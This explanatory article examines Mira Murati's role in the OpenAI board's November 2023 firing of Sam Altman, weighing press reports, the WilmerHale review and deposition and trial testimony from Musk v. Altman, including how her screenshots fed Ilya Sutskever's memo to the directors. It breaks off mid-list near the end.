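# Mira Murati's Role in the November 2023 Firing of Sam Altman

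## The firing, the people and the sources of evidence

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Investors and most of the staff revolted, and Altman had his job back within five days. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Murati had played a pivotal part in his removal. She disputed that account, and the dispute over her role has continued since, at first through anonymous sources and later through sworn testimony.

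### OpenAI's board and structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 its founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, and in 2019 they created one. The nonprofit kept control of the new company and capped what investors could earn from it. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and got a minority stake but no seat on the board. The directors of the nonprofit therefore had the power to fire OpenAI's chief executive, and their duty was to its mission rather than to shareholders.

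In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not agreed on replacements.

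OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. With six directors on the board, a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote for Altman's removal, so all three independent directors and Sutskever had to agree to it.

Murati had no vote on the firing. She had been on OpenAI's leadership team for five years, reported to Altman, and ran the company's research, product and safety functions, as OpenAI (2023) noted in announcing her appointment as interim chief. Few people were better placed to know whether what Altman told the directors about products and safety reviews was true. Any complaint about him would have been awkward to raise, because only the board had authority over him and its chairman, Brockman, was his closest ally. The reporting lines were also blurred. Altman wrote to staff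 after his return that he and Brockman were partners in running the company and had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart."

Murati could therefore influence the decision only through what she told the four people who could vote, what documents she gave them, and whether they could count on her to take over.

### The five days

- Thursday 16 November. Sutskever texted Altman in the evening to ask for a call at noon the next day. By Brockman's account, posted on X after the firing, Murati learned of the decision that night, before the rest of the management team.
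- Friday 17 November. At about noon in San Francisco, the four directors told Altman over a video call that he was out. They took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company within hours, as did three senior researchers. Murati became interim chief executive.
- Saturday 18 November. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in an internal memo that the board had not acted in response to "malfeasance." He put the firing down to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the directors. Talks about Altman's return were already under way.
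- Sunday 19 November. Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. In the employee letter, 745 of about 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, and apologised in public for his part in the firing.
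- Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November. Late on Tuesday, California time, the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive, though not as a director, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two newcomers: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers.

Murati went back to being chief technology officer. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked her for "serving the mission, the team, and the company selflessly throughout."

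The directors had given one reason for firing Altman. In their statement of 17 November, they wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered the board in doing its job. They did not say what he had been less than candid about, who had supplied the evidence or how long the review had taken, and they added almost nothing in public during the five days. Because of this silence, they failed to persuade the staff, and people were left to guess who had been behind the decision.

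### The WilmerHale review

An investigation was part of the deal for Altman's return. The new board appointed a committee of two, Taylor and Summers, to oversee it. Neither had been a director at the time of the firing. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted "dozens of interviews," including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat.

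WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry about OpenAI's finances, the safety or security of its products, how fast it was developing them, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. According to WilmerHale, the directors acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion," but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

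WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal, but conduct can be a fair ground for dismissal without requiring it, and the firm did not say the directors were wrong. It also concluded that their statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." That conclusion concerns what the directors thought. The published findings do not settle whether Altman had in fact been less than candid.

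Those findings come from the most thorough inquiry into the firing, but the public version, a few paragraphs long, offers almost no evidence of Murati's role. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted at the time that OpenAI had released only a summary. The summary contains no interview material or list of witnesses, and it does not name Murati. The closest it comes to mentioning her is a reference to "management and governance issues that had been brought to the prior Board's attention," without identifying who raised them.

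### Musk v. Altman

The missing evidence later came from a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, and filed the federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded and enriching themselves through the for-profit company, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed from their posts and as much as $150 billion given to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor to his own AI company, xAI.

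The firing was relevant to Musk's lawsuit because his lawyers argued that Altman and his colleagues had come to treat the nonprofit as a shell. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors had used their power over the company by firing Altman, but the decision was reversed within a week. The firing also bore on whether Altman was honest. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers cited the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman when he took the stand.

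Most of that testimony came from depositions, in which lawyers for both sides question a witness under oath before the trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever gave his in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 and confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. Murati, Toner and McCauley also gave depositions in 2025. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of all four transcripts, as the technology journalist Alex Heath described in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026).

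The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Field and Lopatto (2026), in their running coverage for The Verge, reported that jurors also saw about an hour of Toner's. On the eighth day they saw segments of McCauley's, in which she seemed nervous and at times halting, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever also testified.

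The depositions gave the public its first detailed list of what the directors had held against Altman. In the passages that Heath published, McCauley agreed that six things had weighed with her and her colleagues:

1. Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
2. His claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. (The deployment safety board, or DSB, was the panel that reviewed new OpenAI models before release.)
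3. His failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without joint safety board review.
4. His failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
5. His false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
6. His false report that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety board review.

Three of the six concern safety reviews, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not a reason for the decision. Both can be true if the directors were troubled by Altman misreporting the reviews rather than by any danger from the models themselves. But the summary alone does not show how much of the dispute was about safety procedure.

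McCauley's list also needs some care, because its loaded words, such as "foot-dragging," "failure" and "misrepresentation," came from the lawyer questioning her. She mostly answered yes, though on the last item she added that the directors had seen screenshots.

Toner described other grievances in her deposition. In an email in April 2023, she said, Altman told the board that D'Angelo's conflicts of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. She came to think that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become a more active director. She also testified that the board had learned only through D'Angelo's inquiries that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. The independent directors therefore had reasons to distrust Altman that did not depend on an informant among the executives, and any estimate of Murati's influence has to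 account for them.

The case ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. They therefore made no finding on whether Altman had misled his board or whether Murati was a reliable witness. Musk announced that he would take the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). An appeal would start with the question of timing, since the verdict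 rested on it.

### What each witness had at stake

Testimony under oath is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because witnesses can be punished for lying and the other side can question them. But none of the people who testified about the firing were neutral.

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with it for researchers and customers, so damage to Altman's reputation does not harm her company. But she had publicly played down her part in the firing, which gives her reason to say that she only answered questions and did not start the process. Her account can be checked against the trial exhibits, which include messages written at the time. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), Hayden Field of The Verge judged that the exhibits "mostly confuse her own story."

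Sutskever also runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. But when he voted to fire Altman, he held a large stake in OpenAI. In a text message during the five days, Lightcap estimated that buying out the employees' shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested stake and $29 billion with it, which implies that his stake was worth about $4 billion. It is unclear whether he has since sold any of it. The size of the stake makes it hard to argue that he acted for money on 17 November. A financial motive fits better with his change of sides three days later, which he explained in his deposition by saying he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed."

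Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the decision and took most of the public blame for how it was carried out. Both have reason to present the case against Altman as strong and to stress that it came from senior people inside the company, since that counters the charge that outsiders acted on a whim. D'Angelo also voted to fire Altman, but he stayed on the board, which in March 2024 unanimously declared Altman the right person to lead OpenAI.

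## What Murati told the directors, and who approached whom

In December 2023, months before any newspaper named Murati, the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior OpenAI leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. They had called him psychologically abusive and blamed him for disorder and delays, and the Post described their complaints as a major factor in the firing. Time magazine reported that month, citing two people familiar with the board's thinking, that the directors misjudged how the staff would react partly because senior leaders had come to them with worries about Altman's behaviour. Neither publication identified these leaders, and the description fitted several of Murati's colleagues as well as her.

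### The New York Times report

Her name came out on 7 March 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. In *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster*, the New York Times relied on unnamed people for an account with five main claims:

1. Murati had sent Altman a private memo about her concerns with his behaviour, and later told directors some of what was in it.
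2. In October 2023 she approached some of the directors with concerns about his leadership.
3. She described a method that Altman used on executives. He would charm people by telling them what they wanted to hear. If they still resisted, or took too long to decide, he would try to damage their credibility.
4. Sutskever approached directors at around the same time with similar complaints.
5. Some directors feared that Murati and Sutskever would leave if nobody dealt with Altman's behaviour, and that other talented staff would follow them.

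The Times also reported that some directors were uneasy about the OpenAI startup fund, so it did not attribute the firing to the two executives alone. Still, its account changed the accepted story. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) noted that, until then, it had looked as if the board had acted on its own. Most people attributed the firing to a quarrel over a paper Toner had co-written, which criticised OpenAI and praised the safety approach of its competitor Anthropic.

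The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the main passages on the blog thezvi, thought the story looked like a leak from at least one former director. Former directors would have known firsthand what Murati had told them. They also stood to gain from the story, because it showed them acting on warnings from inside the company. After the review ended, Toner and McCauley released their own statement, which did not mention Murati. They wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

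Mowshowitz doubted that fear of losing two executives was the main motive, since firing Altman was bound to drive out other valuable people, starting with Brockman. He allowed that the fear might explain the timing. McCauley's later testimony supports his doubt, since none of the six grievances she confirmed was about keeping Murati or Sutskever. Mowshowitz also noticed that the Times described Altman's alleged treatment of people without giving a specific incident. That made the charge hard to test until the depositions supplied some incidents.

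### What Murati denied and what she conceded

Murati replied the same evening in a Slack note to staff. She called her partnership with Altman "strong and productive" and wrote that she had "not been shy about sharing feedback with him directly." She wrote, "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam," but said that when "individual board members reached out directly" to her for feedback, she provided it, and it was "all feedback Sam already knew." She said this did not mean she was "responsible for or supported the old board's actions," which she still found "perplexing" and had fought "aggressively."

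The next day she posted the note on X with a short preface. She welcomed the end of the review and accused the previous board of trying to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims" so that its members would look better in the press.

The Decoder's headline said that Murati denied being involved in the firing, which goes further than her own words. She denied initiating contact with the directors and denied wanting or supporting the outcome. She conceded that more than one director had asked her about Altman and that she had answered. She did not dispute that the private memo existed, and her remark that Altman had already heard all of her feedback suggests that she had shared her criticisms with him in some form. Her only challenge to the Times's description of what she had told the directors about his methods was the general phrase "misleading claims."

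The two accounts barely conflict on the substance of her complaints. Mowshowitz thought both could be literally true. That is plausible, because a director who called Murati with a general question and got a long list of grievances might well remember her as the person who raised them.

Murati's claim that she was not responsible is weaker. Toner testified that the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own, as Field reported from the trial, and that the directors' conversations with Murati were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam." Toner voted for the firing and spoke under oath, so her testimony is much better evidence for that part of the Times report than the paper's anonymous sources. Toner's wording also implies that the board had concerns before Murati added to them. Three of McCauley's six items, including the launch of ChatGPT without notice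 to the board, support this because they were dealings between Altman and the directors themselves, who did not need an executive to tell them about those events.

Altman publicly supported Murati, thanking her on X when he rejoined the board on 8 March for "our strong partnership and her leadership during the drama." This shows little about what he believed, since he had good reason to present a united management that day. The Times account outlasted the rebuttal. When Murati resigned in September 2024, Fortune (2024) stated as fact that she had played a role in ousting Altman, and cited the Times for the claim that the board had seized on her criticism to remove him.

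### Sutskever's denial and the order of contacts

Sutskever also denied approaching the board. In March 2024, his lawyer told the Times that the claim was "categorically false."

Sutskever's own testimony is very hard to reconcile with that. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that before writing his memo he had discussed Altman with the independent directors and told them that Altman lied and set his executives against one another. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, he explained, because it was "not feasible" until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

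Toner said in video testimony that a starting point for the decision to fire Altman was when Sutskever reached out to her and confided some of his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Anyone who took the lawyer's denial to mean that Sutskever had not brought complaints about Altman to his fellow directors was misled. The denial can be defended on a literal reading, because Sutskever sat on the board and so in a sense could not approach it from outside. He also testified that the independent directors had asked him for the memo, but they asked only after he had talked to them.

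Sutskever's contact with Toner was unusual. He said he had dealt with her "not too frequently" during 2023 before their conversation about Altman's management. He found the paper she published that October "strange," discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and "at least at one point" expressed support for removing her or asking her to go. He may have changed his mind about Toner within a few weeks. He may also have gone along with Altman to hide his talks with her and the other independent directors.

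If Toner is right, Sutskever, not Murati, made the first move in her case. That fits Murati's note well, since a director who had just heard one senior colleague describe Altman as a bad manager would naturally want to ask the chief technology officer, who worked with him every day. It does not prove that this happened. Ortutay and O'Brien do not report whether Sutskever told Toner to talk to Murati, and Toner spoke of "a" starting point, which leaves room for others. Murati could already have been in touch with D'Angelo or McCauley.

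The journalist Keach Hagey reconstructed these weeks in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 and in a book, *The Optimist*, that May. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short summary of Hagey's account, begins with Murati expressing doubts about Altman's leadership to "other board members," after which she, Toner and Sutskever started to document what he did. That order is weak evidence that Murati approached the directors first, because the summary is loosely worded (Murati was never a board member) and she could have expressed her doubts in answer to a question.

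That leaves only anonymous sources for the claim that Murati went first. The Post, Time and the Times all wrote that executives had "approached" the board, but only the Times named her, and all three may have talked to the same few people. Murati's signed denial and Toner's sworn account of how it began for Toner weigh against the claim. Toner had no obvious motive to play down Murati's initiative, since an unsolicited complaint from Murati would have made the directors' decision look better founded. Murati's version of who contacted whom is therefore more likely, though the collapse of Sutskever's denial is a reason not to treat hers as settled.

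### Her complaints about Altman

The best evidence of what Murati thought of Altman's management is a document she wrote more than a year before the firing. It is dated 30 September 2022, and she apparently gave it to him directly. Field, who described it after lawyers produced it in *Musk v. Altman*, quoted a series of complaints about how he ran the company:

- "Constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn."
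- OpenAI talked about focus, but in practice its approach was "do-everything and do it fast," because staff were under constant pressure to change priorities and move people around.
- Altman and the executive team disagreed about how much the applied AI team mattered.
- Murati was learning of Altman's concerns from other people. She wanted him to bring them to her, since going round her "undermines the leadership of the company."
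- The company's top goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number." Doing what users wanted, she wrote, was not in OpenAI's DNA.

According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, the revenue target came from Microsoft. It had told Altman that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure its next investment, a $10 billion deal that the two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022. Some of the pressure Murati described therefore came from outside OpenAI, and her complaint was about how Altman passed it on.

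Murati wrote that Altman often told her the company was too slow or that some team was failing, while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She also proposed remedies, writing that he should "get informed." When he was unsure, he should come directly to her and set up detailed reviews until he understood the situation, and he should propose changes through official channels.

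A subordinate who writes like this expects her boss to stay and wants him to do the job differently. In the passages that Field quoted, Murati accused Altman of haste, inconsistency and going behind her back. She did not accuse him of lying, or of charming people and then destroying their credibility, accusations she reportedly made to the directors in October 2023. Her opinion may have hardened over the intervening year, or she may have been franker in conversation than on paper. The Times's sources may also have made her remarks sound harsher than they were. Her assurance that the directors heard only "feedback Sam already knew" is therefore well supported for her complaints about priorities and reporting lines, but much less so for the charge of manipulation.

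This document may be the private memo in the Times report, since both were written criticisms of Altman that Murati gave him before the autumn of 2023. But Field does not say they are the same, and the Times's sources dated the memo only by saying that Murati had sent it before she talked to the directors. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also referred to a screenshot of "Mira's review of Sam" in Sutskever's memo. That review could be the 2022 document, the private memo, both or neither.

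By 2023 Murati's complaints also covered Brockman. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises Hagey's account, in which Murati told the board that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman bypassed her by going straight to Altman. The complaint about Brockman resembles her 2022 request that Altman use official channels, and it fits the blurred reporting lines that Altman admitted to after his return.

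The Sutskever memo also has a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback," which discusses the presence of Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, at Murati's meetings with Altman. An executive could easily take HR's presence at a private meeting as a warning, but a manager could have an innocent reason for it, such as wanting a mediator or a witness when relations were tense. Sutskever chose the harsher reading without checking it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he never spoke to Yoon about these events and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so.

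If Murati did see Yoon's presence as retaliation, she would have had good reason not to take her complaints to the board unprompted, since Altman and Brockman both had seats on it. She would also have had plenty to say once an independent director asked her in private.

In her deposition, Murati stood by the criticisms in the 2022 document and described her concerns as "completely management related." She said she had a very hard job in a complicated organisation and had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job." Khaleej Times reported that in the same testimony she accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," of setting executives against each other and of deceiving her at times. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she also testified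 that he had told her something false about whether a new model needed a safety review. On the stand, Altman rejected such descriptions and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

"Management related" is a mild label for deceit. It suited Murati, who also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, but it may have been sincere. An executive who cannot rely on what her boss tells her has a management problem, and she can try to solve it by asking him to change, as Murati did in 2022. The directors, by contrast, depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company, and their main power over him was to dismiss him. Toner described the behaviour that led to the firing as a matter of "his honesty and candor" and of his resistance to the board's oversight.

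## How Murati's material entered Sutskever's memo

Much of what Murati knew about Altman also reached the independent directors in writing, through Sutskever. After he told them what he thought of Altman, they asked him for evidence. In his partially unsealed deposition, he said that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, though all three directors may have made it together. He could not recall the exact words, but said D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots.

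Sutskever turned to Murati for material. He testified that "most or all" of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and that he used them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence." The first page of the 52-page memo repeated what he had already told the directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying."

Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. At the end of the deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received that memo, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. It is not public, so nobody outside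 the case can tell whether Murati contributed to it.

Murati may have known what Sutskever was doing with her screenshots. He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the final memo, but did not definitely remember doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. If she read it, she knew before the firing that her material was part of a written case against Altman; otherwise, she may have thought she was helping a colleague who shared her frustrations. But Sutskever was also a director, so anything she gave him went to a board member. Her statement that she never reached out to the board can still be literally true if he asked her for the screenshots, which is likely because D'Angelo's question had prompted him to look for them.

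### What came from Murati and what did not

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the material in parts of the memo had come from. Her questions pointed to the obvious criticism that the case against Altman rested on one executive's word. His answers make it possible to sort the items they discussed roughly by source.

| Subject in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Kind of evidence |
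|---|---|---|
| Safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Screenshots and her account |
| Texts between Altman and Brockman | Murati, he thought | Screenshot |
| "Mira's review of Sam" | Murati | Screenshot |
| Altman setting Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Murati | Her account of her own experience |
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap | Hearsay |
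| Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe | Murati | Hearsay |
| Altman's response to Dario Amodei's demands | Sutskever | His own knowledge, in part |
| Altman's dealings with Jakub Pachocki | Sutskever | His own experience, in part |

The screenshots depend less on Murati's reliability than the rest of her material does. A message Altman wrote is evidence of what he wrote, no matter who copied it. But Murati chose which screenshots to provide, and the directors could not see the messages before and after them.

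The story about Daniela Amodei is weaker evidence because it depends on Murati's reading of Altman's motives. Amodei had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, so the episode was at least two years old. Murati could describe from experience how Altman had treated her, but she was less well placed to know what he had told Amodei, and Sutskever did not ask Amodei.

The hearsay is the worst part of the memo. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been "pushed out from YC for similar behaviors," referring to Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run. Lightcap had told Murati this, and she had told Sutskever. Sutskever never asked Lightcap, a senior colleague, about it. He also never asked Brockman about the claim that Stripe had "essentially fired" him. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had "fully believed the information that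 Mira was giving me." The Y Combinator story could have done real damage because it suggested to the directors that a previous employer had judged Altman on the same conduct.

Sutskever knew about some other matters himself. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, who, according to the memo, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever admitted that he did not know the exact conditions, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint is about indecision and does not seem to support a charge of lying.

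The episode with Pachocki, a senior researcher, supports that charge better. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run." Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him, though he presumably learned from Pachocki what Altman had told Pachocki. The memo's section on this episode may also be one of its longest. By the exhibit's page numbers, it begins on the memo's 21st page, and the next section that Eddy raised begins on the 37th. It could therefore fill as many as 16 of the 52 pages, although there may be other sections in between, and it may also include some of Murati's screenshots.

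Murati was the source for six of the eight items in the table. That count probably overstates her share of the memo, because most of the items were chosen by Eddy, who had good reason to pick those that made the memo look poorly supported. The claim that nearly everything came from one person is close to right for the screenshots but wrong for the accusations as a whole. It is also wrong about Sutskever's opinion of Altman, which he had formed and shared with the directors before he wrote the memo.

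The criticism still has force, because if one person reports six incidents of a man misleading people and has misjudged his motives, all six reports may be wrong in the same direction. One mistaken report would do much less harm to the case if the six had come from different people. A reader of the memo could easily mistake the number of examples for independent confirmation.

### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

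One accusation appears in the memo, in McCauley's list of reasons for the firing and in Murati's later sworn testimony, so readers can compare Sutskever's version with his source's. In the memo, its heading was "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." Jason was Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. Altman had allegedly misled Murati about whether Kwon thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the deployment safety board (DSB). The memo apparently also described Kwon as disturbed by his discussions with Altman, since Eddy asked Sutskever whether he knew that to be true.

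All the screenshots in this section of the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. Two years later, he still did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. He also conceded that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review: "back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but only "through secondhand knowledge." This gap is serious because Altman had little reason to lie about the lawyers' opinion unless he wanted to avoid the review.

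Murati's deposition supplies some of what the memo lacked. As Peters reported, she testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No." She had then checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between the two men's accounts. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that the New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which matches the memo.

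On the main point, Sutskever had passed on what Murati later swore to, and she had spoken to both Altman and Kwon. The accusation is better supported now than when Sutskever sent it. The incident counted against Altman because of what he had said, and Murati's testimony makes clear that it did not lead to an unreviewed release.

Murati's testimony does not prove that Altman lied. He may have heard a firmer answer than Kwon meant to give, especially if the legal advice was hedged, or Kwon may have been more cautious with Murati than with him. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). If the procedures were that loose, people could honestly disagree about which models needed a review. But Murati said specifically that Altman had told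 her the lawyers had reached a decision, and a chief executive should know whether they had. A conversation with Kwon would have helped to settle the question in 2023.

Altman replied in general terms at the trial. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board," and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). A misunderstanding could plausibly explain the GPT-4 Turbo incident, but these answers do not address what Kwon had told him. His complaint that he had not heard some of the accusations is fair, since Sutskever had deliberately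 kept the memo from him.

### Sutskever's second thoughts and his trial testimony

Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter. Sutskever said no, and he did not withdraw the accusation. But he regretted how he had gone about it, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation."

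Sutskever had some reason to be gentle with OpenAI. He testified in his deposition that he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. By the trial, his stake was worth about $7 billion, and Musk's lawyers cited it when they asked the judge to let them treat him as a hostile witness. She refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

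Testifying on 11 May 2026, Sutskever nevertheless stood by the substance of the memo. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed he had written it and that it described a pattern of lying that was causing a loss of trust and productivity. He told the jury he had supported the firing because an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help a company reach "any grand goal." He also criticized his fellow directors, who in his view had lacked experience, rushed the process and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good." His support for the memo's conclusion is more credible because it was not useful to OpenAI, unlike his criticism of the directors and his remarks on firsthand knowledge.

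Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. That is hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he had only been considering Altman's removal during that year and collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. Bloomberg's wording, that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, fits the deposition better. A year-long effort to gather evidence, using her screenshots, would make Murati look much more like a partner in it.

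Reuters also reported that Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time." Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, which follows the Reuters story almost word for word, instead reports that the two discussed Altman's behaviour for a long time and then discussed removing him. Only the Reuters wording suggests that Murati took part in months of talks about removing Altman.

In both versions, Murati discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever before it happened, but neither records what she said about it. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, and she could have discussed the idea at length and still opposed it. But if Sutskever's testimony is right, she had heard the idea of firing Altman before 16 November. In that case, her March 2024 comment that she found the old board's actions "perplexing" is believable only if she meant the timing or the way the directors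 went about it.

### How much the memo mattered

The memo named people who could have confirmed or corrected it. Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had acted on those suggestions, and he had not discussed them with the other directors. To his knowledge, nobody had spoken to Welinder. Sutskever himself had contacted none of the people the memo named. He could easily have assumed that the directors would do the checking, and they could easily have assumed that he had already done it.

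Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or sought the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Brockman testified that he learned of his removal from the board in an eight-minute call in which nobody gave him a reason (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in the same running coverage).

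Secrecy is the best defence of what they left undone, but it justifies only part of it. If Altman could make the discussions disappear once he heard of them, as Sutskever feared, every additional interview put the decision at risk. Lightcap or Kwon might have told Altman about a conversation, but checking existing records held by the company or its outside lawyers need not have alerted him. Sutskever also gave a different reason for not contacting people, saying that it had not occurred to him.

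The independent directors were not relying on the memo alone, however. They had spoken to Murati themselves, so they could question its main source, even if that did not give them a second one. They also had grounds of their own:

- **The startup fund.** This was a $175 million fund, and Altman said that he did not benefit from owning it, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. Even if that is true, it does not explain why the directors had to find out about his ownership for themselves.
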